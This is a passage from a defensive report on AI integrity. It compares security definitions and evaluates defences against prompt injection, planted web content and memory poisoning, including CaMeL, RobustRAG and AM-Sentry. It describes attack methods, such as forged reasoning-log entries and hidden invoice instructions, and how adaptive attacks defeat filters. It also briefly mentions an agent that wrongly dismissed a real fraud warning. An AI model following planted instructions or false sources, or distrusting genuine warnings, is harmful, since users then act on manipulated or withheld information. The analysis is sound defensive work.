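The "ring" policy also allows a program to read anything, but its level stays fixed and it may only change data at or below that level. The program itself has to check what it reads. Many business assistants work roughly like this today, with limits on what they can change and few limits on what they can read. The checking is left to the language model, which often fails at it, as the experiments with planted documents show. (Some newer systems enforce rules closer to Biba's stricter policies.)

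### Records that match the world

Biba wrote for the military. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about keeping secrets. They based their integrity model on bookkeeping.

In the Clark–Wilson model, staff can change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, such as one that enters every payment on both sides of the ledger. No single person may carry out a whole transaction. For example, one employee orders the goods, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment, so fraud requires at least two people to cooperate.

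Under Clark and Wilson's model, an approved program that takes in unchecked data from outside must also either turn it into a valid record or reject it. C's bid would remain unchecked until such a program had processed it, even after the firm had uploaded it to its own document store. This rule suits a business that has to deal with strangers because it lets information in once it has passed a check, whereas Biba's strict policy would stop a trusted program from reading the bid at all.

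Clark and Wilson's most useful idea for this question is external consistency, which means that a record agrees with the thing it describes. If a stock list shows 100 laptops and the storeroom holds 97, the list is wrong, even if nobody has tampered with it and its totals add up. Clark and Wilson recognised that a computer usually can't check the storeroom, so they relied on separation of duties to keep records accurate. An employee who counts the laptops has no reason to repeat the figure given by the employee who ordered them.

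By this standard, C's false claim damages integrity as soon as the firm records it as a fact about B. To remedy this, someone should check B's reliability without relying on the assistant's comparison, for example by phoning B's customers.

The paper led to a workshop on integrity policy in October 1987. The position papers NIST published include one on how to implement the Clark–Wilson policy with the technology of the time and another that proposed an alternative to level-based policies such as Biba's.

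### Parker's six elements

By the 1990s most specialists defined their field by the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International, who had studied more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse, thought this definition was dangerously oversimplified. In *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (1995), he added authenticity, utility and possession.

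Parker defended each of the six elements with a story about a loss that, in Parker's view, none of the other five covered. In the story for possession, burglars steal every copy of a company's files and hold them for ransom without reading them. For utility, someone encrypts the only copy of valuable data and loses the key. For authenticity, a distributor sells an obscure publisher's book under the name of a famous publisher. The book is complete and sound, so it has integrity in Parker's sense, but the publisher's name on it is false.

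Parker limited "integrity" to completeness, soundness and adherence to a code of conduct, and used "authenticity" to mean that information is genuine and fits the facts. He complained that other specialists had stretched "integrity" to cover both. By these definitions, C's claim about B's failures causes a loss of authenticity, as do most attacks that use planted content.

Integrity and authenticity call for different controls. For integrity, Parker recommended sequence numbers and checksums, which show whether anything is missing or out of order. For authenticity, he recommended confirming names, balances and deliveries, and using digital signatures. A firm that thinks only about missing or altered data might never confirm a supplier's claims. But Parker's list of threats puts integrity and authenticity under one heading, with entries such as producing false data and misrepresentation. A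 team that reads "integrity" broadly enough would therefore plan for the same threats without the separate term "authenticity".

Official definitions do not settle the question. The U.S. Code refers to "improper" changes, which can include authorised ones, and counts authenticity as part of integrity. Authenticity usually concerns origin, however, so C's website would pass that test because it does come from C, while the comparison site that C secretly owns would fail. ISO/IEC 27000, the international vocabulary standard for information security management, defines integrity as accuracy and completeness and mentions neither permission nor attackers. Under this definition, a firm could call any false figure in its records an integrity failure, whoever caused it.

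### The case for keeping the triad

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that the triad is still the most meaningful way to describe what can go wrong with an AI system. Their definition of integrity covers the input data, the model and the output, and includes protection against incorrect and unreliable responses as well as altered ones.

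Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker tries to win. In this version, a condition called φ is true when an answer is valid for a given question and the background material supplied with it. "Valid" means correct, useful and harmless. The rules list what the attacker can do, such as inspect the model, add training data or add background material. The attacker wins if the system gives an answer that makes φ false. (A further condition excludes trivial wins, for instance when an attacker trains a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can.)

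C's web page fits this game well. C can add background material and wins if the assistant gives an invalid recommendation. It doesn't matter whether C had permission to publish the page.

The game also separates attacks from ordinary mistakes. If the system gives valid answers with probability p when nobody interferes, the attacker's advantage is

advantage = P(invalid answer during the attack) − (1 − p)

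Suppose 5 per cent of the assistant's recommendations are normally invalid, and C's page raises that to 35 per cent. C's advantage is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can gain more than some small advantage. The 5 per cent error rate without an attack is a matter of safety, which Villa and colleagues define as preventing unintentional harm.

However, as Villa and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can write a program that computes φ. Judging whether an answer is useful takes a person, and correctness is no easier to define for a general assistant. They suggest dividing the work between a "creative" AI that proposes answers and a "boring" one that accepts or rejects them, and prove that the combination is secure if both parts are. But the boring AI has to recognise a valid answer while under attack, and they expect it to be about as complex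 as the creative one. The proof is useful to a designer who already has two secure parts, but a firm choosing a payroll supplier doesn't have them.

Who chooses φ also matters. Villa and colleagues point out that, without regulation, a model's provider has unusual authority over what counts as true. If a software vendor had a secret deal with C and built its assistant to favour C, every recommendation of C would meet the vendor's objectives. The firm would need its own φ to call this a failure.

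The formal work supports the triad less firmly than it first appears to. It counts leaked data, false answers and outages as breaches of the same condition, φ. What counts as a breach therefore depends on how φ is defined, and confidentiality, integrity and availability are examples of what it can require.

Banerjee and Aarne keep the triad simpler by defining integrity narrowly, in terms of secret or unauthorised changes. They apply it mainly to the model, its training data and the machines it runs on. The strength of this definition is that people can check it, since access controls and tamper-proof logs can show who changed a model, although they can't show whether an answer is true. The word "secret" also covers a developer's employee who is allowed to change the model but hides what the change does.

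Banerjee and Aarne attribute the poor state of AI integrity to neglect rather than a fault in the triad. Developers lose revenue when their systems are down, so they work to maintain availability. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting models from theft. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity.

One of their examples of an integrity attack, Pliny the Liberator's attack on DeepSeek's R1, is hard to fit to the definition because it reportedly relied on public text rather than a break-in. The definition can still cover it, because the text secretly changed the model during training, whereas C's page leaves the assistant's model unchanged. An AI developer can reasonably focus on whether its model is intact, but the buyer of payroll services needs the answer to be right.

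### The case for reading integrity broadly

Bruce Schneier wants to widen the definition of integrity and treat integrity as the main security problem for AI. He argues this in several essays on his blog, Schneier on Security, some written with Davi Ottenheimer. *The Age of Integrity* contrasts a narrow meaning, that nobody tampers with data in storage or in transit, with a broad one, that data is correct from collection to deletion, so that honest mistakes also count as integrity failures. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* adds completeness and quality to the definition, and compares an AI system to a scientific instrument that needs calibration to stay in line with reality.

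Schneier supports this with an analogy. If a company leaves customers' personal data exposed on its website, people call that a privacy breach even if no outsider ever looks at it. By the same logic, a system that can't guarantee the accuracy of its data has an integrity breach even if nobody has manipulated anything. The analogy is good, but it better supports calling weak protection a breach than calling every error one. A company can fix an exposed database, but even a carefully run system will sometimes contain a wrong figure.

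In *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, Schneier and Ottenheimer divide integrity into four areas. Input integrity concerns the quality and source of the data entering a system. Processing integrity concerns whether the system handles that data correctly, and storage integrity concerns whether the data stays correct afterwards. Contextual integrity means using information in ways that respect the expectations under which people shared it. Schneier and Ottenheimer class prompt injection as a failure of input integrity, which would put C's misleading page in the same group.

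The broad definition suits the victim, who can lose as much from an honest mistake as from an attack. Some controls also work against both. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, catches typing errors and some frauds. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Schneier gave it as an example of integrity in human affairs.

Other controls work only against accidents. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, show this with two ways of protecting a message. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise on the line changes a digit, the number no longer matches and the receiver knows something is wrong. An attacker who changes the message can simply compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that also depends on a secret key. If the firm protected B's bid with checksums alone, it would notice a damaged file but not a careful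 forgery. (Neither method helps with C's web page, which was false from the start.)

The broad definition also covers many kinds of failure. Schneier and Ottenheimer's list of past failures includes the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, after one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. It includes a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, which most people would call a failure of confidentiality. It also includes the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, which most people experienced as a failure of availability. Schneier told the conference audience that no malicious actor was behind the CrowdStrike outage, but that integrity failures with widespread harm are security failures.

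These examples can reasonably be called integrity failures, because faulty data or code caused the outage and one event can be a failure of both integrity and availability. But if nearly every computer failure starts with something incorrect, that label gives little help in deciding what to do next, since a unit-conversion error calls for better testing while a lying supplier has to be checked.

Schneier's claim that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks is stronger, because it doesn't depend on counting accidents. Prompt injection and the stickers that researchers put on road signs to fool self-driving cars both exploit a model's difficulty in telling legitimate material from malicious material. The essays also tie integrity to the rise of a decentralised "Web 3.0", but the argument about AI doesn't require it.

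### The case for adding to the triad

Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, proposes adding trust and autonomy to the triad. Trust means that a system's claims have been checked and deserve belief, and autonomy means that people keep control of their decisions. Aydin argues that the triad fails because the new attacks use authorised inputs, target the way a system reasons and damage the quality of decisions, so they don't trigger the usual alarms. C's page fits this description closely. It gives the assistant a poor reason to believe something about B, which is a trust problem, and C thereby steers the manager's choice, which is an autonomy problem.

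Aydin, an independent researcher, ran 12,180 trials on seven AI models and a smaller study with 151 people. The most interesting result is that the same defence could help one model and harm another. Aydin measures a defence's effectiveness as

effectiveness = 1 − (attack success with the defence ÷ attack success without it)

Effectiveness ranged from 0.96, a 96 per cent reduction in successful attacks, to −1.35, which would mean, for example, a rise in the attack success rate from 20 to 47 per cent. The defences that backfired this badly were prompts that told the model to verify information. In tests where the attacker fed a model false claims about its context, the median effectiveness was −0.32, so the defence typically led to more successful attacks. These tests did not include document retrieval, so they don't show how such prompts would affect an assistant that fetches C's bid.

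The risk scores are less convincing. Aydin rescales them so that the lowest of the seven types of weakness gets 0 and the highest gets 10. The lowest type is therefore scored as having no inherent risk, although attacks of that type succeeded in about 22 per cent of trials in the median model. A firm that took the score literally would ignore that weakness.

The new letters may also be unnecessary. Aydin matches all seven weaknesses to entries in OWASP's list of risks for language models, so security teams already had names for them. Aydin's main practical proposal is to test how an AI system reasons under attack before deploying it. This is a good idea, and a firm could do it under the heading of integrity.

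*AI Security Map*, by Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company KDDI Research, keeps the confidentiality, integrity and availability model and extends it. The first part of the map covers what an AI system should provide. Those three properties are its core, and others, such as fairness and explainability, depend on them. The second part covers effects on people and society, such as violations of privacy or copyright.

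In the payroll case, C's planted text would first damage the integrity of the assistant's answer. The comparison would then be unfair to B, which would lose a contract it deserved. The firm could easily overlook B if it asked only whether its own information was intact. The map therefore helps identify who should hear about an attack, although it doesn't add a new way to stop one.

The map's second part also includes harm from AI that works properly but has a malicious user. The misuse category in the NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues is related but narrower, since it covers only attackers who get round an owner's restrictions. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write fifty fake customer reviews for C, and C rewords the request until it complies. C has made the chatbot do something its owner forbade, but nobody has misled C. Vassilev and colleagues evidently saw that the triad does not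 describe this kind of misuse well.

If C then posts the reviews and the firm's assistant treats them as genuine, the firm suffers an integrity attack. NIST's extra category therefore covers one way of producing planted content, while the effect on the reader is still an integrity violation. The category is evidence that the triad is incomplete for generative AI, but not that the triad misses the attacks on business information.

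### Four cases

The differences are easiest to see in four versions of the payroll comparison, each of which ends with the assistant recommending C.

- **Edited record.** C breaks into the firm's document store and raises the price in B's bid.
- **Public page.** C's website falsely reports that B's system failed three times, and the assistant believes it.
- **Saved memory.** A button on C's blog makes the assistant save a note that the employee trusts C.
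- **Invented figure.** The assistant makes up a $9,000 set-up fee for B, without anyone's interference.

| Definition of a failure | Edited record | Public page | Saved memory | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes information against its controller's wishes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Someone secretly or without permission modifies the AI system | Yes, if the document store is part of the system | No | Yes, if the memory is part of the system | No |
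| An attacker makes the system give an invalid answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information is inaccurate for any reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triad plus trust and autonomy | Yes, as integrity | Yes, as trust | Yes, as trust | Yes, as trust |

The top two rows are the permission-based definitions of Saltzer and Schroeder and of Banerjee and Aarne. The middle row is the approach of Villa and colleagues. NIST's definition of an integrity violation, which concerns a system that misperforms to an attacker's benefit, gives the same results as the middle row. The bottom two rows are Schneier's broad reading and Aydin's extension.

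Everyone agrees that editing the record is an integrity attack. The firm's security team knows how to look up who opened the file, restore the old price and close the gap that let C in.

Whether the saved memory counts as an integrity violation depends on whose permission matters. The assistant is allowed to save notes, so a log would record a normal save. Someone who looks only for broken access rules will find nothing, though asking the employee would quickly reveal that the note is false.

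In the case of the public page, the firm has no data to restore and no intruder to lock out. It can decide which sites its assistant may use for claims about a competitor, and someone can ask B about the failures. Under the permission-based definitions, neither task belongs to the security team.

The writers split differently over the invented figure. Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem, because security deals with deliberate attacks. In practice, the complaint would then go to whoever built or chose the assistant. They can test how often it invents fees, whereas looking for an intruder would waste time.

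### Who should act?

A company can agree that accuracy is part of integrity and still leave fact-checking to the people who know the facts. Schneier's examples of integrity outside computing include copy editing and peer review, which editors and scientists do. A common objection to the broad definition is that it makes security staff answerable for the truth. They can find out who changed a file, but they have no special knowledge of whether B's system failed last year, and a team responsible for every wrong figure in a company would do little else. That is a good reason not to give security staff the job of checking facts, but it doesn't refute the definition.

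The narrow definition has the opposite problem, because it can leave nobody responsible for planted content. The security team sees no break-in and closes the case. The purchasing department assumes that IT has made sure the assistant is reliable. The vendor points out that the customer chose which documents the assistant could read. C keeps the contract even though all three positions are defensible.

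New goals could help if they lead to controls that people would otherwise overlook. Parker defended authenticity on these grounds. His argument works against a definition of integrity limited to missing or altered data, because a team looking only for altered files would not think to confirm C's claims with someone other than C. It is weaker against NIST's definition, which already covers false material from a permitted source. The same objection applies to trust and autonomy. They describe real problems, but a firm using NIST's definition would already have reason to test its assistant against misleading sources and to let people overrule it.

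The triad can therefore cover these attacks, provided that integrity refers to what the system is for and not just to who may edit what. This is closer to Biba's 1977 definition than to any recent one. It excludes the invented figure, which seems right for a definition of an attack. But if an honest trade magazine misreported B's failures, the assistant would make the same mistake for the same reason, and nobody would have attacked it. The firm can't see the author's intentions when it finds the error, so it should handle deliberate and honest errors the same way at first and consider blame later.

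A business can divide responsibility by the kind of question. The security team can decide which outsiders are able to influence the assistant, and through which documents, notes and websites. The purchasing department can decide whether a claim about a supplier is true, ideally through someone who has not relied on the assistant, as Clark and Wilson's separation of duties suggests. Whoever runs the assistant can measure how often it makes mistakes when nobody interferes, because without that baseline an attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary errors.

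All of this depends on whether the firm has said what the assistant is for. An assistant told only to "compare payroll suppliers" has arguably done its job even if it repeats C's sales claims. But repeating C's story about B is clearly a failure if the firm told the assistant to rank suppliers by price, security and reliability, and to accept no supplier's claim about a rival without independent evidence.

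## Which technical defences work, and what do they cost?

Training and filtering protect a firm if software can recognise an attack. Information-flow control limits what a manipulated model can do when software misses one, as it sometimes will. Comparing sources helps if the attacker controls only a few of them, and a digital signature helps if the signer got the facts right. Most of these defences also use extra computing or block useful material, even when nobody is attacking.

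### Training models to ignore planted instructions

AI developers train models to read documents, web pages and tool results without following instructions contained in them. OpenAI does this by training an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and several defending models against each other, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and still finishes its original task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting, they could learn to refuse to read anything.

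GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 through outside material succeeded in 84 per cent of a set of scenarios. OpenAI has trained its models on such attacks since GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model itself. Supplier C would attack through a document instead, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks through tools and outside content succeed more often.

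The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark for that kind of attack. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded, according to test results from Anthropic reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
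| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% |

OpenAI itself reports much better figures, with over 97 per cent accuracy on several indirect-injection benchmarks. The two results may be compatible. If each attempt had a 1.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.985¹⁵, or about 20 per cent.

However, real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan result in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 99 per cent by the hundredth. Some scenarios apparently resist almost every attack while others fail quickly, so a low average can hide one weak task.

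By December 2026 Gray Swan was publishing its own comparison of models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data and the scores are harder to inflate. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which firms can download and run themselves, 94.3 per cent of the time. A firm that moved its assistant from Argon to Nemotron to save money would raise this risk about fortyfold.

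Even the best models sometimes fail to resist attacks. Those in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks, succeeded against top models from every provider. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, says no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim seems to conflict with the 2.5 per cent attack success rate Gray Swan reported for the same model.

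Training models to resist manipulated inputs has little downside for customers. OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training jobs, but reports that its models became no less capable and no more likely to refuse legitimate requests. A model can still learn to be too distrustful, like the simulated buyer that dismissed a real fraud warning as an injection and paid the scammer.

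The larger weakness is that this training teaches models to resist instructions, and a false claim that B's payroll system failed three times contains none. In Chen and colleagues' web test, false claims misled the models far more often than hidden instructions did.

### Filtering inputs

A filter checks text before the main model reads or acts on it. Simple filters search for known phrases. Others use a second language model to flag text that looks malicious.

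Filters work best on top of a resistant model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser-based attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. Extra safeguards did less for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When it operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat.

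A filter that looks for commands will miss most attacks phrased as false facts or polite requests. Torres and colleagues ran their GhostWriter emails through two filters designed to catch prompt injection. DataFilter, a model trained for this job, caught none of them. A ChatGPT model with a suitable prompt caught 85 per cent of the emails that gave orders, but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

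False alarms are the main drawback. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) notes that one detector cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent when no attack was under way. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a firm's assistant reads 10,000 documents, of which 10 are malicious, and the filter catches 90 per cent of those but flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 100 of its 109 alarms will be false. Employees who see this every week will soon start ignoring the warnings.

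Published detection rates also tend to fall sharply when an attacker adapts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, including filters, special prompts and training models to resist attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each one succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

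Pulipaka and colleagues saw the same thing with a system prompt they had tuned to stop an assistant from saving false memories. The assistant still saved them in 6.2 per cent of cases with Kimi K2.6 and 0.4 per cent with DeepSeek V4. When the attack was adapted to the new prompt, the rates rose to 64.6 and 21.8 per cent. A low attack success rate reported by a vendor therefore means little unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to beat it.

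### Limiting what untrusted data can influence

In information-flow control, ordinary software outside the model labels each piece of data with its source and enforces rules on what data from that source may affect. The defence therefore doesn't depend on detecting the attack. It applies Biba's 1970s idea of integrity levels.

The best-known defensive design for AI agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the firm has hired B, and an employee tells an agent to pay B's March invoice. An impostor has emailed an invoice in B's name, with a different account number and hidden instructions for AI agents to pay that account. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

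1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, look up B's account in the supplier register and pay. This model never sees the email, so the hidden text can't change the plan.
2. A separate reading model extracts the amount from the invoice. It has no tools and can't make a payment. If it obeys the hidden text, the worst it can do is return a wrong amount.
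3. The software that runs the program labels the amount "from an outside email" and the account number "from the supplier register". Any value that the program calculates from these inherits their labels.
4. Before the payment goes out, the software compares the labels and values with the firm's rules.

The table shows how two sensible rules would treat different values.

| Value | Source | Rule | Result |
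|---|---|---|---|
| B's usual account | Supplier register, which only finance staff can edit | Accounts must come from the register | Allowed |
| New account | Invoice | Accounts must come from the register | Blocked |
| $4,000, the contract fee | Invoice | Amounts must match the contract, or a person approves | Allowed |
| $9,000 | Invoice | Amounts must match the contract, or a person approves | Sent for approval |

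The new account would appear in the plan only if the employee had asked the agent to use the details on the invoice. In that case, the rule would stop the payment, however convincing the email was. If the fake invoice is for exactly $4,000, the agent pays B for an invoice that B never sent, but the thief gets nothing.

Someone has to write these rules, and strict rules are easy to get wrong. A rule that every value in a payment must come from inside the firm would block all invoices, because suppliers write them. A rule that requires an employee to approve every doubtful value can produce so many requests that the employee stops reading them.

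*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which allows more flexible planning than CaMeL. CaMeL's planning model writes the program in advance, while the model in FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. If the model reads untrusted text, FIDES treats its whole context as untrusted and stops it from taking consequential actions such as payments.

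To avoid that, FIDES can store the invoice under a name such as "document 1", which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the invoice itself. If the planning model needs information from the invoice, it can query an isolated model whose answer is restricted, for example to yes or no. A hidden instruction could still make that answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an account number or a new command.

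On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. It used nearly three times as many tokens, so each task cost more to run. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped all of the benchmark's injection attacks when its rules were on. Reasoning models lost less usefulness under these rules than other models, because they were better at planning around documents they couldn't read.

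These guarantees are better than what a filter can offer because they don't weaken when an attacker finds a new wording. But they cover only the actions and sources that the rules describe correctly. If C broke into the supplier register and changed B's account number, the agent would pay C and every label would look right.

### Why these rules can't make a false report true

Suppose the employee asks the same protected agent to compare A, B and C. The planning model writes a harmless program that opens the three bids and the suppliers' websites, has the reading model summarise them and shows the employee the result. The summary includes C's claim that B's system failed three times. No step breaks a rule, because the employee asked for a summary and is allowed to see one.

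Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL can't prevent an attack that only makes an email summary inaccurate, without redirecting data or actions.

The labels can still help here by showing the employee that the claim about B came from C's website. They can also stop the error from spreading. For example, if purchasing software drafts contracts from the agent's recommendations, a rule can block any contract that relies on untrusted text until someone has confirmed that text. A label could also stay on the comparison when it enters the firm's document store, as in one of Biba's policies.

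A firm could also ban the agent from using anything a supplier writes about a rival. That rule would remove C's claim about B, along with any true warnings. It would not remove C's exaggerations about itself, and the firm can hardly compare suppliers without reading their offers.

### Asking each source separately

To get more accurate answers, the firm needs several sources and a way to keep a few bad ones from deciding the result. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed such a method, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can't discredit the others.

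Suppose the firm asks whether B or C had fewer payroll failures last year, and the system retrieves ten passages. Without interference, seven answers favour B and three favour C. C then plants two passages that replace two of those favouring B in the top ten, and the vote is tied at 5 to 5. With one planted passage, B would still have won 6 to 4.

More generally, let the winner have a votes and the runner-up b, and let the attacker replace m passages. In the worst case, each replacement takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. The result becomes a − m against b + m, so the winner is safe only if

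a − b > 2m

The table applies this to ten passages.

| Vote without an attack | One planted | Two planted | Three planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 8 to 2 | 7 to 3 | 6 to 4 |
| 8 to 2 | 7 to 3 | 6 to 4 | 5 to 5 |
| 7 to 3 | 6 to 4 | 5 to 5 | 4 to 6 |
| 6 to 4 | 5 to 5 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 7 |

The firm sees only the final vote, which may already include planted passages. With a 7 to 3 vote for B and two planted passages, B's win is genuine if both are among C's three votes. But if both are among B's seven, honest passages in their place could have produced a tie. The firm can't tell which is the case, so a 7 to 3 vote rules out that one planted passage decided the result, but it takes 8 to 2 to rule out that two did.

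This guarantee is mathematical and holds whatever the planted passages contain, provided that there are no more of them than the firm assumed. Xiang and colleagues' main tests used ten passages and guarded against one malicious passage. In the earlier example, C had written three of the five passages that the assistant retrieved, so C would have won a vote 3 to 2.

Most business answers are longer than a single name, and differently worded answers can't be counted as matching votes. For these, RobustRAG can extract keywords from the answer generated from each passage, keep those that appear in enough answers, and have the model write a final answer from them. This filters out a false claim that occurs in only one passage.

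A method that requires sources to agree will also discard true claims that appear in only one source, such as a single trade journal's report of C's data breach. It has trouble, too, when an answer needs facts from several documents. If one passage gives B's monthly fee and another its set-up fee, neither is enough on its own to work out the yearly cost.

Passages that don't answer the question also weaken this kind of defence. If nine of the ten don't mention payroll failures, RobustRAG leaves them out, and the remaining passage's answer wins by one vote to none. That margin is too small to protect against even one planted passage, so a careful system should report that it has too little evidence. Korn's debate design, which also started with one copy of the model per passage, often gave no definite answer even without an attack.

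### Sources that copy one another

The formula counts passages, but C may need to plant only one story. If three trade sites copy C's false report about B, four of the top ten passages contain it. A vote that would have been 7 to 3 for B can then become 3 to 7, even though the firm thought it was protected against one dishonest source.

Copying can inflate an honest majority too, for instance if all seven passages in B's favour repeat one press release.

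Counting each original source once would solve this, if the firm could identify the originals. Software can group pages that share sentences or link to the same report. Matching rewritten articles is far harder, and language models make rewriting easy. Software also can't detect that C secretly owns the comparison site, and it can't easily connect accounts that are made to look unrelated, like those in the Chinese promotion network.

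A firm can avoid part of this problem by choosing for itself which sources get a vote. For example, it could count one vote each from an auditor's report, a regulator's register and a customer whom B did not recommend. There would be fewer votes, but C would find it much harder to control two of them.

Voting can also protect against false training records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the training records into groups, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. If a fixed rule assigns each record to one group, a false record can change only one vote.

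Suppose the lender divides its loans into 51 groups by account number and trains one model on each group. For one applicant, 40 models vote to refuse and 11 to approve. An employee who changes 11 defaults to "repaid" can change at most 11 votes, so the lender would still refuse by at least 29 votes to 22. But 250 fabricated loans could reach every group, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The lender also has to train 51 models, each on only about 20 of the 1,000 loans in the affected segment, so their ordinary predictions may get worse.

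### Checking what an assistant remembers

Memory controls can act when an assistant saves a note, when it retrieves one, or at both points. AM-Sentry, which Torres and colleagues built to defend against their own GhostWriter attack, acts at both. A language model scores each proposed note, and a fixed formula determines whether the assistant saves it. A second check screens saved notes before they enter a conversation.

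The middle of its three settings shows how much depends on the scores. The model rates a note's utility u, trustworthiness r, type t and origin o from 0 to 1. The software saves the note only if

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t × (1 − o) < 0.6

The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.5 for a preference and 0 for a fact. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. Suppose C's email leads the assistant to propose the note that the employee trusts C on payroll. The note counts as a preference, so it scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 on the risk test and passes. If its utility and trustworthiness are both rated medium (0.5), it scores 0.5 on the usefulness test and passes that too.

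With those type scores, the risk test can reject instructions but never a preference or a fact, even from an unknown sender. That probably explains why this setting still saved at least 70 per cent of the malicious notes that merely stated something false.

In the strictest setting, one model checks each note against a seven-point list, including where it came from, whether it contradicts other notes and whether anyone can verify its claim. A second model then looks for signs that the note has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, the agents saved 15 per cent of the malicious notes, down from nearly all. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, they still saved 77 per cent.

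Adding the retrieval check cut the attacks' overall success rate from about 60 per cent without a defence to below 12 per cent, or 20 per cent with Llama. The agents lost little usefulness. In the memory design that Torres and colleagues examined most closely, answer quality, scored from 0 to 1, typically fell by no more than 0.04.

Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about AM-Sentry. Any check that relies on a note's source also has a gap, because "Summarize with AI" buttons put their instructions into the user's own message. AM-Sentry gives user statements its highest score for origin.

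SENTINEL protects a different kind of memory, the log that some agents keep of their past reasoning. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this log. An attacker who can write to it adds false entries recording that the agent has already done some check, then adds more entries that cite the earlier ones. In the payroll case, a forged entry might record that the agent had verified C's references in several previous reviews. The agent would then skip the check because its own records show it as finished.

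SENTINEL looks for five signs of forgery:

- a reasoning entry from an outside source
- a claim about more past runs than the log contains
- an unusual number of stock phrases about established practice
- an implausibly perfect record
- an opening typical of forged entries

SENTINEL rejects entries that score above 0.5. Each sign adds at most 0.2 to the score, so an entry must show at least three signs to be rejected.

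SENTINEL checks entries by matching text patterns and doesn't call a language model, so each check takes less than a thousandth of a second. It cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 0 per cent against an agent that imports patient records, from 48 to 0 per cent against a shopping agent, and from 52 to 6 per cent against an agent that answers questions. It also let through all 326 harmless entries in the test.

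Those results overstate SENTINEL's effectiveness, because Karamchandani and colleagues derived the suspicious phrases from the attack's own templates. In a preliminary test, an attacker who knew the patterns reworded the entries, and SENTINEL gave no significant protection. It would also miss C's note about the employee's trust, because the note doesn't resemble a reasoning log.

Bhowmik measured the side effects of memory defences when there is no attack. The study ran four simple defences on five long, harmless conversations, three times each, with the same model throughout. It measured how much stored or retrieved material each defence blocked.

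| Defence | Harmless material blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
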